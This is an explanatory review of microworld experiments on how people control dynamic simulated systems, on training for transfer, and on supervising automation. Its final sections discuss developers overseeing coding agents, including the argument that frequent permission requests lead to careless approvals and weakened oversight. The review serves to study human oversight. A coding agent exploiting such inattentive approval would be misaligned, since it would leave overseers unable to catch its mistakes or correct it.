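Hsiao and Richardson suggest that the kind of feedback matters more than the number of links. Suppose a mistake leaves a variable 10 points too high. If the links halve any error each round, 1.25 points remain after three rounds, but if they increase it by half, it grows to nearly 34. A system with many links that shrink errors can be easier to control than a simple one, so the number of variables or links is a poor guide to difficulty.

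The results also seem to conflict on whether people learn. Sterman's beer-game teams and Moxnes's reindeer owners did badly, while operators of the water plant eventually processed nearly all the water on time. Much of this conflict comes from the number of attempts, since the first two groups had only one. Practice improved performance in almost all the studies that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed. Even the 20 mathematics students in a 1979 experiment had great difficulty at first when landing a simulated spacecraft, but they came to recognise how it behaved over 20 attempts.

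However, more attempts do not always bring people close to good control. After five games, Paich and Sterman's students still earned less than two-thirds of what a naive rule earned. The clearest learning happened in systems that repeated nearly the same events in every run, where remembering earlier runs helps. How often people see a full cycle may also matter. In 1993 Bakken found that people performed better in simulated markets that rose and fell more frequently, though the evidence that they learned more was marginal.

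The experiments also conflict on whether good controllers can explain what they do. Some participants who controlled the cold store well could not state their rules, much like those who managed the sugar factory. Sanderson suspected that people in such experiments had practised too little. She varied practice from four blocks of trials to two days and found that control and verbalizable knowledge improved together. But she also used a different test of knowledge, so longer practice may not fully explain her result. In the sugar factory, a negative correlation between control and verbalizable knowledge can arise simply because good controllers see fewer situations.

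### Between the laboratory and the field

Dörner and Brehmer (1993), in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*, defended the method as a way to escape the "narrow straits" of the laboratory without taking on the problems of field research. A laboratory puzzle gives the experimenter control but leaves out most of what makes real systems hard. A field study of a mayor keeps that difficulty, but researchers cannot give a second mayor the same town to run. In a microworld, all participants can start with the same simulated town and still face delays and side effects.

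Dörner and Brehmer thought that this would require researchers to give up looking for laws that tie a response to a stimulus, "in favor of more cybernetic conceptions", which treat the person and the system as parts of a single loop. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, replied that a feedback loop is still made of causes and effects, which experimenters can vary. Brehmer's own work supports Funke's reply, because he varied the kind of delay in his fire simulation and compared the results.

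Fieldwork is still necessary alongside microworlds. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* describes the two as complementary, with some researchers watching professionals at work and developing models while others test hypotheses in simulations. Critics have disputed both advantages claimed for microworlds, their realism and the control they give the experimenter.

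### The theory inside the simulation

Every simulation is built on its author's beliefs about how a town or a company works, so a participant who fails may understand real companies well but disagree with the author.

Some of the assumptions built into the Tailorshop are odd. Sager, Barth and colleagues, in *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, translated the original program into equations. They found that advertising raises demand only up to a limit, while delivery vans raise it without limit. At a price of 50 per shirt, each extra van lets the company sell about 35 to 42 more shirts a month, provided it has made them. A manager can therefore keep increasing profit indefinitely by buying more vans.

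The program's maintenance formula also contains an error. The programmer evidently meant to spread the money over all the machines, but the formula gives almost no weight to the larger type, so a company that owns only large machines can keep them in perfect order for one unit of money a month.

None of Sager and colleagues' 174 participants discovered the programming error involving vans, since each played only once. People in a related study played several times and did discover it, and the scores they got from it would have made them look like brilliant managers.

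One defence of microworlds is that researchers can read the program and correct it, which nobody can do with a real company. Realism also matters less in studies of how people explore an unfamiliar system, where the program has to be consistent but need not resemble a real shirt factory. The objection is much stronger against the conclusion that a participant with a bad score would manage a real company badly.

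### What a good score means

The usual Tailorshop score is the company's worth at the end of the year, which makes it hard to tell which decisions were good. Monthly profit can also mislead, because an investment looks like a loss in the month the manager makes it. In the version Sager and colleagues studied, raw material cost 5.19 per shirt in one month and between 6.77 and 8.02 in the next four. A manager who stocked up in the cheap month would report a poor result for that month but save money later.

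Sager and colleagues therefore had a computer work out the best final balance each participant could still reach in each of the twelve months, which meant solving 2,088 optimization problems. If a participant could still have finished with 400,000 before the March decisions but only 385,000 after them, those decisions cost 15,000, even if the company's balance rose that month. Averaged over the participants, the best final balance still possible was about 398,000 at the outset and 221,000 by the start of the last month.

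These figures are less exact than they look. They allow fractions of workers and machines, and the solutions are the best that fairly fast software could find, with no proof that they are optimal. Software that can prove optimality needed about three seconds for the last month alone. For the last two months together, it ran out of memory after seven hours.

The computer also had access to every future price, and the participants did not. Some of the money they were counted as losing could therefore have been earned only by someone who knew those prices in advance. But luck did not favour some participants over others, because the program drew the same random numbers for everyone.

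The goal is still arbitrary even when the optimum can be computed. For one participant, the best plan for the last month was to stop advertising, buy no material, spend almost nothing on maintenance, sell about three machines and dismiss about five workers. This is sensible only because the game ends, and it would be foolish for a real manager who expects the company to continue after that month.

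For most participants, the old and new scores led to similar conclusions, mainly because hardly anyone made the clever investments that only the new score rewards. So the flaws of the old score probably distorted results only a little in studies where people played once. They could distort results much more when people practise, since experienced players are more likely to invest early.

A low score may also reflect a hard system. Hsiao and Richardson object to the conclusion that people are bad at dynamic systems in general, because the difficulty of a task limits how well anyone can do. In the sugar factory, for example, chance sometimes makes even a manager who knows the rule miss the target. These limits are a good reason to compare people with the best possible play under the same conditions, though they don't explain why some people did worse than a simple rule.

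### One person, one run

Low correlations between repeated runs of the Tailorshop suggest that a single run is an unreliable basis for judging a person. Funke points out that two runs should not agree perfectly, because people learn from the first. Some researchers went further and argued that performance inherently depends on the particular situation. Strohschneider's work partly fits this view. Scores on Moro and on an abstract system called VEKTOR each correlated with parts of an intelligence test, but not significantly with each other.

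The experimenter also has less control than in an ordinary experiment. Everyone starts with the same town, but after the first decision each participant is dealing with a different town, partly created by their own choices. Two mayors may face different problems in year five because one of them raised taxes in year one.

Dörner concluded that researchers should study individuals closely and simulate their thinking, and in 1989 he made the case with a fable. Green turtles from space drive through pipes and polish them wherever they find dust. Scientists test the turtles under coloured lights and calculate that the colour explains 15 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. A turtle's previous action explains another 11 per cent, but the scientists still have no idea what the turtles are doing. A scientist's child, who has spent a long time watching and playing with the turtles, works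 out what they are doing.

Funke replied that the fable is an objection to one statistical technique, not to the experimental method. He suggested restarting the system more often from the same or similar conditions, and comparing each result with what would have happened if nobody had acted. If a company would lose 3,000 a month without intervention, for example, a participant who ends the year 20,000 down has done 16,000 better than doing nothing. Both changes make scores more reliable, though frequent restarts would also remove the slow side effects that Dörner wanted to study.

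### Comparing one study with another

Researchers have used so many different systems, instructions and scores that their results can rarely be combined. Hsiao and Richardson reviewed 33 studies and counted 60 hypotheses but only 153 tests, an average of fewer than three per hypothesis, and many hypotheses were tested only once. Their review covered mostly English-language work and ends in 1997, before MicroDYN existed.

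Two studies of delay show how hard it can be to compare experiments. Brehmer (1990) compared a group with delays to one without and found that people took longer over their decisions when the system had delays. Diehl and Sterman (1995) varied the length of the delay and found that people did not take longer as it increased. Hsiao and Richardson speculate that people may stop coping beyond some length of delay, but the two experiments also used different tasks, so their results can't show whether this explains the difference.

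Some studies tested too much at once. The 1985 experiment in which people predicted predator and prey numbers used more than 20 measures and tested more than 30 hypotheses. With 30 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 79 per cent.

No general measure of a system's complexity exists that would put results on one scale. Buchner notes that critics have repeatedly faulted the field for lacking a theory. Hsiao and Richardson recommend running more experiments on the same few tasks, such as the sugar factory and the fire simulation. That would help with questions like the one about decision time. But if everyone used one system, nobody would know whether a result held in others. The finding that delay harms performance is convincing largely because it comes from such different systems.

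### Students and professionals

Students are easy to recruit, but they have not run a town or fought a forest fire. Hsiao and Richardson, citing Buchner's review, describe a study in which economic aid professionals with six to eight years of experience did better than postgraduates about to enter the same career. The professionals were better at taking conflicting goals into account. It is unclear whether they had learned this at work or whether people who lacked the skill had left the profession.

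Other professionals had no such advantage. Most of the people who built too many fishing boats in Moxnes's experiment worked in the fisheries sector, and executives played the beer game much as students did. Rahmandad and Gary's managers did worse than other participants when the simulated firm did not work as they expected. Experience may help when a simulation behaves like the world a person knows and hurt when it does not. This would fit Bakken's finding that business students mastered a simulated property market better than a simulated oil tanker market, if they were more familiar with property.

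Researchers have sometimes used poor substitutes for expertise. In 1984 Funke and Hussy gave 24 people the same task either as a moon landing or as a cooking problem, assuming that men would be experts in the first and women in the second. The expected advantage did not appear, but we can learn little about experts from this because the assumption was poor.

If microworlds are realistic, how people perform in them should be related to how they perform at work. According to Funke, researchers turned to dynamic systems partly because traditional intelligence tests predicted performance poorly outside school and university. In the results with police officers and with the Tailorshop, microworld scores were modestly related to supervisors' ratings after allowing for intelligence or reasoning. This makes microworlds somewhat useful for choosing staff, but it does not show that people make the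 same errors at work as in the simulation. A test can rank employees correctly even if they all do much better on the job, where they have colleagues, routines and years to learn.

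## Training people to control dynamic systems

Employers can use microworlds to train staff as well as to choose them. People who practise on one simulated system get better at controlling it, but Kretzschmar and Süß (2015), in *A study on the training of complex problem solving competence*, call this finding "quite trivial". A company that trains its managers on the Tailorshop wants them to run the company better, so the training has to produce transfer, meaning that people can use what they learned on one system to control another.

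Near transfer is transfer to a system with the same structure but a new story, as from the palm house to the cold store. Far transfer is transfer to a system with a different structure, as from the cold store to the beer game, or to work outside the laboratory, such as running a real refrigeration plant. Even near transfer can fail. People who had learned to deal with Broadbent's computer person were no better at running a simulated bus governed by the same equation.

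### Advice and reflection

Dörner's group trained some of the participants who played mayor of Lohhausen. According to Funke, one group received general information about strategy and another received advice on tactics. Both groups found the training helpful, but neither governed the town better than a third group that had no training. General advice may have failed because learners still have to do the hardest part, which is working out how the particular system behaves. A mayor who knows that decisions have side effects still has to find out what a wage cut does in Lohhausen.

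Two later experiments, which asked people to reflect on their own decisions, had better results. In *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, business students ran the chocolate company CHOCO FINE for at least eight simulated months. Beforehand, 36 of them attended a ten-minute lesson on the steps of decision making and kept a handout that asked what they had done well, what they could do better and how they could use the steps more effectively. Their average balance was $1.66 million, compared with $1.22 million for the 29 students who had no lesson, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations. The company had started with $2.18 million, so both groups lost money on average.

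This is a very large effect for ten minutes of teaching. But the researchers assigned whole classes to the two conditions, so other differences between the classes may have contributed. They also claim that the least reflective students gained most, although their test of this was not statistically significant.

Evans, Güss and Boot (2011), in *Metacognitive Prompting Aids Dynamic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 69 students to three groups. Everyone fought simulated forest fires for ten minutes. Halfway through, one group answered three questions about what they understood, what they did not understand and what they would do differently. Another group solved anagrams, and the third continued without a break.

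| Halfway through | Forest saved | Units set to extinguish fires, 30 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection questions | 79% | 4.8 of 6 |
| Anagrams | 68% | 4.6 of 6 |
| No break | 61% | 3.6 of 6 |

The questions clearly helped compared with no break, but their advantage over the anagrams could be due to chance. A pause alone might help by giving people time to remember the "extinguish" command, which the player must switch on before a unit in this game will spray water. The last column shows that people in both groups that had a break switched it on for more units. Remembering this command would not help anyone control a different system, and neither experiment tested whether the benefits transferred to one.

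### Teaching the structure

People who know more about a system's structure usually control it better, but this may be because intelligent people are better at both learning the structure and controlling the system. Experimenters can test whether the knowledge itself helps by deciding who receives it. Goode and Beckmann (2010), in *You need to know*, gave 75 people complete, partial or no information about a system's structure and had them steer it towards specific goals. Those with complete information controlled it best, and those with none did no better than chance.

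It is less certain how badly people do without any information. *Structural Knowledge, Control Performance and Reasoning Ability in Complex Problem Solving Tasks* (2008) reports an experiment with 60 students and the same three conditions. Control again improved with knowledge of the structure, but it was better than random in every condition.

In a later experiment, Goode and Beckmann asked whether teaching still helps people who have already explored a system on their own. They had 98 people explore a system and try to control it. They then taught half the group its structure, and everyone tried to control it again. The teaching improved control immediately, though the size of the gain depended on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

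Earlier attempts had mixed results. Funke reports that in 1981, people who had a diagram of the Tailorshop did better after 15 simulated months than people without one. In 1993 Putz-Osterloh gave people a diagram of a different system. They did no better than a control group at first, but they did better when both groups moved on to a modified version of the system. They may have needed the first task to learn how to use the diagram.

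In 1992 Heineken and colleagues had people control a simulated temperature for 1,200 steps, and told half of them in advance how late the feedback would arrive. The warning did not improve their control either, although even people with a long delay eventually learned the task. Someone who knows that a reading is ten steps old still has to work out what the temperature will be by the time an action takes effect.

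Teaching a system's structure also requires a teacher who knows it. The programmer of a microworld knows its structure, but nobody knows the complete structure of a real fishery or economy.

### Exploring without a target

When no one can teach people how a system is structured, they have to discover it themselves, and having a target to reach can make this harder. Someone who reaches the target by changing two inputs at once may stop there without learning which one was responsible.

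In 1996 Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak found that people who learned a system while pursuing a specific target could reach that target, but did worse than people who had explored freely when the target changed. They argued that a specific target encourages people to search for steps that lead to it rather than for the rules that link the variables. *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of this research, also discusses an explanation based on John Sweller's cognitive load theory, in which comparing the current state with the target uses up mental capacity that people need for learning.

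*Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008) reports that people without a specific goal performed more accurately than people with one, whether they had learned by operating the system or by watching. Where it would be too risky to let beginners experiment, a trainer could therefore have them watch without a specific goal.

However, free exploration does not help everyone. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman had people predict how a balance scale would behave with weights at different distances from the centre. Some people without a specific goal discovered the rule. Among those who did not discover it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on difficult problems. A balance scale does not change by itself, so this result may not hold for dynamic systems, where learners have to keep up with changes while they explore.

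### Feedback that explains

Most microworlds report results, such as this year's profit, and leave participants to work out the causes. *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment* (Langley, 1995) tested whether explanations would help. Langley had 64 management students play a group of independent oil producers, who decided each year how much new capacity to approve. They played six rounds of 25 simulated years, and demand and the other producers' strategies differed from round to round.

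About 16 students saw only their results. Another group could also click on a diagram of the industry's feedback loops to see what makes each variable rise or fall. A third group had help forming a decision rule, and a fourth had both kinds of help. Langley removed the help after three rounds.

The explanations helped students do better while they had them, but the other students kept improving, and by the sixth round the groups performed similarly. Among students who had used the diagram, 56 per cent beat a computed benchmark in the third and fourth rounds, but only 35 per cent did so in the sixth.

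Part of the reason may be that students hardly read the explanations. On average they spent seven minutes on them in the first round and less than a minute and a half in the third. Their course grade depended on their written logs, not on their profits, so they had little reason to study the explanations.

### Slower, harder and more varied practice

People practised and were tested on the same water purification plant with the same events, so the benefit of slow practice there is not evidence of transfer.

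Gonzalez, in *Cognitive Models of Training Principles and the Instance-Based Learning Tool*, describes the principle that difficulty during training slows people down at first but helps them remember the skill and transfer it later. She applies it to a simulated radar task in which people look for enemy targets, in some conditions while counting unusual tones. She uses the data mainly to compare two computer models of learning, so the paper gives little evidence of how much the harder practice helps people. The task is also more about detecting targets than controlling a system.

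In 1989, Dörner proposed having people practise on several very different systems, which he called flexibility training. It was meant to teach them what holds for all such systems, for example that one has to explore before acting. Kretzschmar and Süß compare this to installing software on an unfamiliar operating system. Knowing the steps for the old system doesn't help, but a person who has used several systems knows to look at the help pages first.

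They tested the idea with university students, half of whom practised at home for about six and a half hours over a week. These students worked with an abstract machine, a publishing house, a coal-fired power station, the Tailorshop and a forest fire. They received no advice or feedback beyond what the simulations showed. All the students then managed FSYS, the simulated forestry company, and answered 11 questions about it.

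| | Trained | Untrained | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 11 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.55 |
| Control score, out of 100 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 0.05 |

So the training helped people learn about a new system but did not noticeably help them control it.

Several weaknesses make the gain in knowledge less certain. Only 110 of the 159 students finished. The trained students had scored about half a standard deviation higher on reasoning beforehand, although the result held when Kretzschmar and Süß adjusted for this. The untrained students did nothing in place of the practice, so the trained students may have learned more about the forest partly because they had become used to simulations of this kind.

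### Courses in system dynamics

Courses in system dynamics teach students to build and run models like those Forrester made of firms. Sterman reported that MIT students understood accumulation better after an introductory course, but he measured this with a pencil-and-paper task. In Moxnes's reindeer experiment, students with some of this training made better use of the analyst's explanation but still kept too many animals.

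Many courses include management flight simulators, in which students usually make decisions year by year. Some teachers suspect that this encourages students to react to the latest result without seeing where a consistent policy leads. McCormack and Ford (1998), in *Impacts of Dynamic Decision Making and Policy Development Modes*, tested an alternative with 38 students in Norway and Massachusetts. The students had to keep a simulated deer population at 30,000 for 40 years by hunting deer, hunting or importing predators, and sowing grass. One group made decisions every year, while the other set a policy at the start and watched the whole simulation run. Each group practised for 20 minutes.

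Before and after, the students answered 25 questions about which variables affect which, and whether the effects are immediate or delayed. Overall, the two groups improved about equally. The students who set policies improved more on questions about simple links and immediate effects, but not on those about long chains and delays, which matter most in such a system. McCormack and Ford tested six hypotheses on a small sample, so even the two positive results need to be replicated.

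### How far the gains carried over

The table sorts the experiments by how much the system used for the test differed from the one used for training.

| System in the test | Training | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Ten-minute lesson and reflection questions | Better |
| The same | Reflection questions halfway through | Better |
| The same | Information about the structure | Better in most experiments |
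| The same, with a new target | Exploration without a target | Better |
| The same, with new demand and rivals | Explanations, later removed | No lasting gain |
| A modified version | Diagram of the original | Better |
| Same equation, similar story | Practice on the original | Better |
| Same equation, very different story | Practice on the original | None |
| Different structure | Practice on five microworlds | None detected |

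A 2005 experiment by Jensen belongs between the last two rows. People practised on a simulation of rabbits and foxes, then did better on the reindeer pasture task. Kretzschmar and Süß point out that the two tasks are quite similar, so these people may have learned about grazing and hunting rather than about dynamic systems in general.

None of the experiments in the table tested whether training helped people at work. The evidence for far transfer therefore comes mainly from one experiment, in which people gained knowledge but did not control the new system better.

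### Why people can know more without controlling better

Suppose a system has two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, X and Y. Each unit of A raises X by 2 and Y by 1, and each unit of B raises Y by 1. A student who draws arrows from A to both outputs and from B to Y has the right diagram. To raise X by 6 and leave Y unchanged, the student has to set A to 3, realise that this also raises Y by 3, and set B to −3 to cancel that side effect. The diagram shows what each input affects, but the student also has to know the strength of every link and work back from the desired effect to the inputs.

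Applying structural knowledge is a skill that people need to practise separately. Preussler's 1998 experiments, in which people practised it extensively, support this. The need for practice would also explain why Berry and Broadbent's 1984 instruction improved control only when participants talked through their decisions.

A test may also measure the wrong kind of knowledge. McCormack and Ford found no correlation between how well students understood the links among deer, predators and grass and how well they controlled the herd. Their questions covered pairs of variables but not the feedback loops that a manager has to deal with. Similarly, a student could know which tree in the simulated forest yields most and how to treat a pest, but still plant too late or run out of money.

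In 1988, Funke and Müller had some people operate a system while others watched. The operators controlled it better afterwards, but the watchers drew better diagrams of its structure. Operating a system gives people practice in choosing actions, while watching may leave them more attention for how its variables are linked.

With the five microworlds, training may also have improved control by too little to detect. Across all the students, knowledge and control correlated at 0.53. If extra knowledge improved control as much as this correlation suggests, one more correct answer would raise the control score by about 6.5 points. The trained students scored only 1.2 points higher, but with about 55 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 points lower to 10 points higher.

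Knowledge improved control in Goode and Beckmann's experiment, where participants learned the actual structure of the system they were about to steer and had already practised steering it. Training on five unrelated microworlds gave participants neither advantage. Kretzschmar and Süß suggest adding guidance on how to apply knowledge, such as making only careful changes to an unstable system, and testing control with more reliable measures than a single run of one simulation.

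## Human supervision of opaque automated systems

People need practice at steering a system as well as knowledge of its structure, and automation takes that practice away. Under supervisory control, an automatic controller steers the plant or aircraft while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes the supervisor's job as managing the use of automatic and manual control. Supervisors must understand both the system and its controller, and they may be unable to see inside either.

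### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so someone who has only watched the plant for years may handle it like a beginner. They also take over only when something is wrong, which is when the job is hardest. If the output then swings, they may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own last correction caused it.

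Operators also need time to build up awareness of the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also feared that the first automated plants relied on skills that their operators had learned through manual control and that later operators would never acquire.

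Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If designers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator also cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

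A working controller can also hide a fault. Suppose an automatic valve keeps a tank at 100 litres. Customers draw 10 litres a minute, and the valve can supply up to 20. A leak starts, and its rate grows steadily by 1 litre a minute every hour. For ten hours the valve opens a little further and the level stays at 100. Then the valve is fully open, and less than two hours later the tank is empty. An operator who watches only the level has no warning for ten hours, although the valve's position would have revealed the leak early. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to report unusual movements and to fail obviously.

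*Process* (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990) describes a simulated distillation plant in which automatic controllers can hide a fault from the operator. Six controllers turn a mixture with about 40 per cent alcohol into one with about 85 per cent. If the experimenter starts a leak, the controllers adjust their valves to keep the readings within limits. The experimenter can also jam a valve or break a controller, which is easier to notice because a reading soon goes out of bounds. Jelsma and Bijlstra developed the simulation because operators of automated plants see too few faults to learn from them. They cite research suggesting that operators' training spends too much time on theory and should teach procedures for handling faults. Bainbridge had warned that procedures cannot cover every fault, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to provide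 intelligence.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or else giving them regular practice on a simulator. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so the practice should teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use methods, and work at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She based the paper's argument on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own.

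### Trust in a simulated dairy

John Lee wrote his thesis at the University of Illinois under Neville Moray. Its four experiments used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, in which operators could leave three controllers on automatic or run them by hand. Lee repeatedly asked the operators how much they trusted the automatic controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control.

A fault lowered operators' trust in the automatic controller over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. Operators' choices between automatic and manual control corresponded to the combination of their trust in the controller and their confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator who rates the controller 7 out of 10 and their own skill 5 will tend to leave the controller on, but will tend to take over if a fault lowers the controller's rating to 4.

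Lee's statistical model used trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal leaning for or against automation. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The personal leanings contributed to this fit, so trust and self-confidence alone explain less of the variation. But the model also described operators' choices in another experiment with different faults.

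Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. Some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Perhaps people recognise a broken machine more readily than their own poor control. Similarly, many beer-game players blamed customers for swings they had caused themselves.

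Trust also affects how closely people watch automation. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), found that operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less, and Lee found that operators looked more often at controllers they did not trust. Dividing attention this way is sensible as long as trust matches reliability, but faults in a trusted controller can go unnoticed for longer.

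Researchers are less sure what trust depends on. Muir and Moray, whose experiment had only 12 participants, all male students, thought trust rested first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and did not find that faith best predicted trust. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, found that dependability was the best predictor throughout, and that trust recovered from a fault if the machine then ran without errors.

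### Showing operators how the plant works

A better display might help supervisors if part of their difficulty is that they cannot see inside the plant. Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Toronto, tested this idea with DURESS, a simulated plant with two water reservoirs. His display was based on ecological interface design, which represents a plant on several levels, from its physical parts to the functions they serve. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994) explain in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies* that earlier improvements to displays relied on ergonomics and did not address the limits of human thinking.

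Suppose water flows into a reservoir at 10 litres a minute and out at 6. An ordinary display shows the two flows and a volume that is rising by 1 litre a minute, and nothing looks wrong. A functional display also shows the balance between the flows, so the operator can see that the volume should be rising by 4 litres a minute. The missing 3 litres point to a leak. The functional display does the subtraction for the operator, the same calculation that many MIT students got wrong with the department store.

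According to *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, no earlier experiment had compared an ecological display with another type. The researchers wanted to know whether such a display helped operators deal with events that were new to them and that the designers had not foreseen. Ecological displays supply structural knowledge, which usually improved control in the training experiments. But Bainbridge argued that people remember information better when they have had to work on it, so operators may learn less about a plant from a display that does this work for them. They would then be worse off if the display failed in an emergency. Designers may therefore have to choose between a display that helps operators more while it works and one that better prepares them to manage without it.

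### When the diagnosis is wrong

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve jams or a sensor fails, an alarm light comes on. The supervisor has to find the cause, order the right repair from a menu and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds that the repair takes. If they order the wrong repair, the light stays red. They also have two small side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

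Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to find and repair every fault, then split them into four groups of 14. One group always worked without help. The other three had an aid that named the cause of each fault, and in two of these groups it did more than that.

Everyone worked without the aid in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the three blocks between, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then gave the wrong cause for the 19th. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. This required opening two to four readings and, for the most complex faults, also trying out control actions.

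| Help from the aid | Average time to find a fault | Got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Longer | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and a list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, and carried out the actions once the student agreed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The aid misdiagnosed one of the 19 faults, and 18 of the 42 students accepted its wrong diagnosis. Students with the aid were faster and diagnosed almost all the other faults correctly, while students without it got about 91 per cent right. A student who accepted every diagnosis without checking would have been right 95 per cent of the time, which is better than working alone. That would not have been a bad policy in this simulation, because a wrong order only wasted time and the light stayed red. It would be much worse where a wrong action does lasting damage or sets off no alarm.

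Of the 18 students who missed the aid's mistake, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking in what they showed.

A second experiment tested this suspicion with 88 other students, who all used the most automated aid. The aid gave them 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. It had also given half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

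| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Had not met an earlier wrong diagnosis | Had met one at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

As soon as the students had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the readings. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which fitted the aid's diagnosis, though the screen had shown a much lower one. They may have overlooked the number or filled a gap in their memory based on the aid's diagnosis.

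Two of the 44 students who had met an early failure made a mistake at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference is only seven people, but the students who had met a failure also checked more, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92 per cent for the others. These students' trust recovered over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses after the failure, but they went on checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that training should let people experience failures. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often at work, because operators would stop trusting it, but a failure during training need not have this effect.

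The students lost less skill than Bainbridge's work would suggest. Those whose aid carried out the repairs were slightly worse at stabilising the oxygen by hand in the last block than in the first, while other aided students improved. No group became worse at diagnosis. But the students used the aid for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually take months or years to develop.

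Professionals accept wrong advice too. In a 2001 study that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots made more correct decisions about ice on the aircraft with an automated aid than without one. When the aid's information was wrong, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, and worse still if it also recommended what to do.

### Developers and their coding agents

Software developers increasingly supervise coding agents, which are programs built on language models that plan a task, edit files and run tests by themselves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use them at work, 12 of them daily. The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits before the agent started, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Setting limits and planning resemble how students in Brehmer's fire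 simulation spread out their units before a fire began.

Developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. They used shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers want efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight. They also cite Huang and co-workers, who observed experienced developers at work and surveyed others. These developers rarely accepted a whole program from one request, and mostly steered and edited the agent's work step by step.

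Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were experienced, so other users may supervise agents differently. The sugar factory studies also showed a weakness of interviews, which is that people who control a system can leave out much of what they do or fail to put it into words. A log of which files a developer opened before approving a change, like the record of mouse clicks in AutoCAMS, would show how much they had checked.

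Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also keeps asking for permission, and after many requests people approve them without paying close attention. Meanwhile they do less of the work themselves, so they lose skill and their sense of what is going on, and become less able to catch a serious mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train many models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach a model to repeat its mistakes.

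This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, and some steps have more support than others. Experiments with AutoCAMS show that people accept wrong advice after a run of correct advice, even if they have been warned. The evidence that overseers lose their skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw it largely from studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and describe some of it as initial. They do not demonstrate the last step, that careless approvals could make the next model worse. Their paper and the interviews with developers are not independent evidence, because their paper cites the interviews and Passi worked on both.

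One proposal is for developers of agents to build in pauses that make people think, and for employers to rotate overseers and give them work that preserves their skills. Microworld research modestly supports using such pauses. Reflection questions helped people fight simulated fires, though much of the benefit may have come from the pause itself.

### What microworlds suggest about AI agents

Experiments with the sugar factory have shown that people can cope with familiar situations without understanding the system, and then fail in new ones. Some developers may be in the same position with their agents, knowing which requests have gone well before but not why, so they cannot tell which new ones will go badly. An agent's good results can also mislead developers because the agent may not repeat them. The language models that beat students at the beer game ran up very different costs when they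 replayed the same game.

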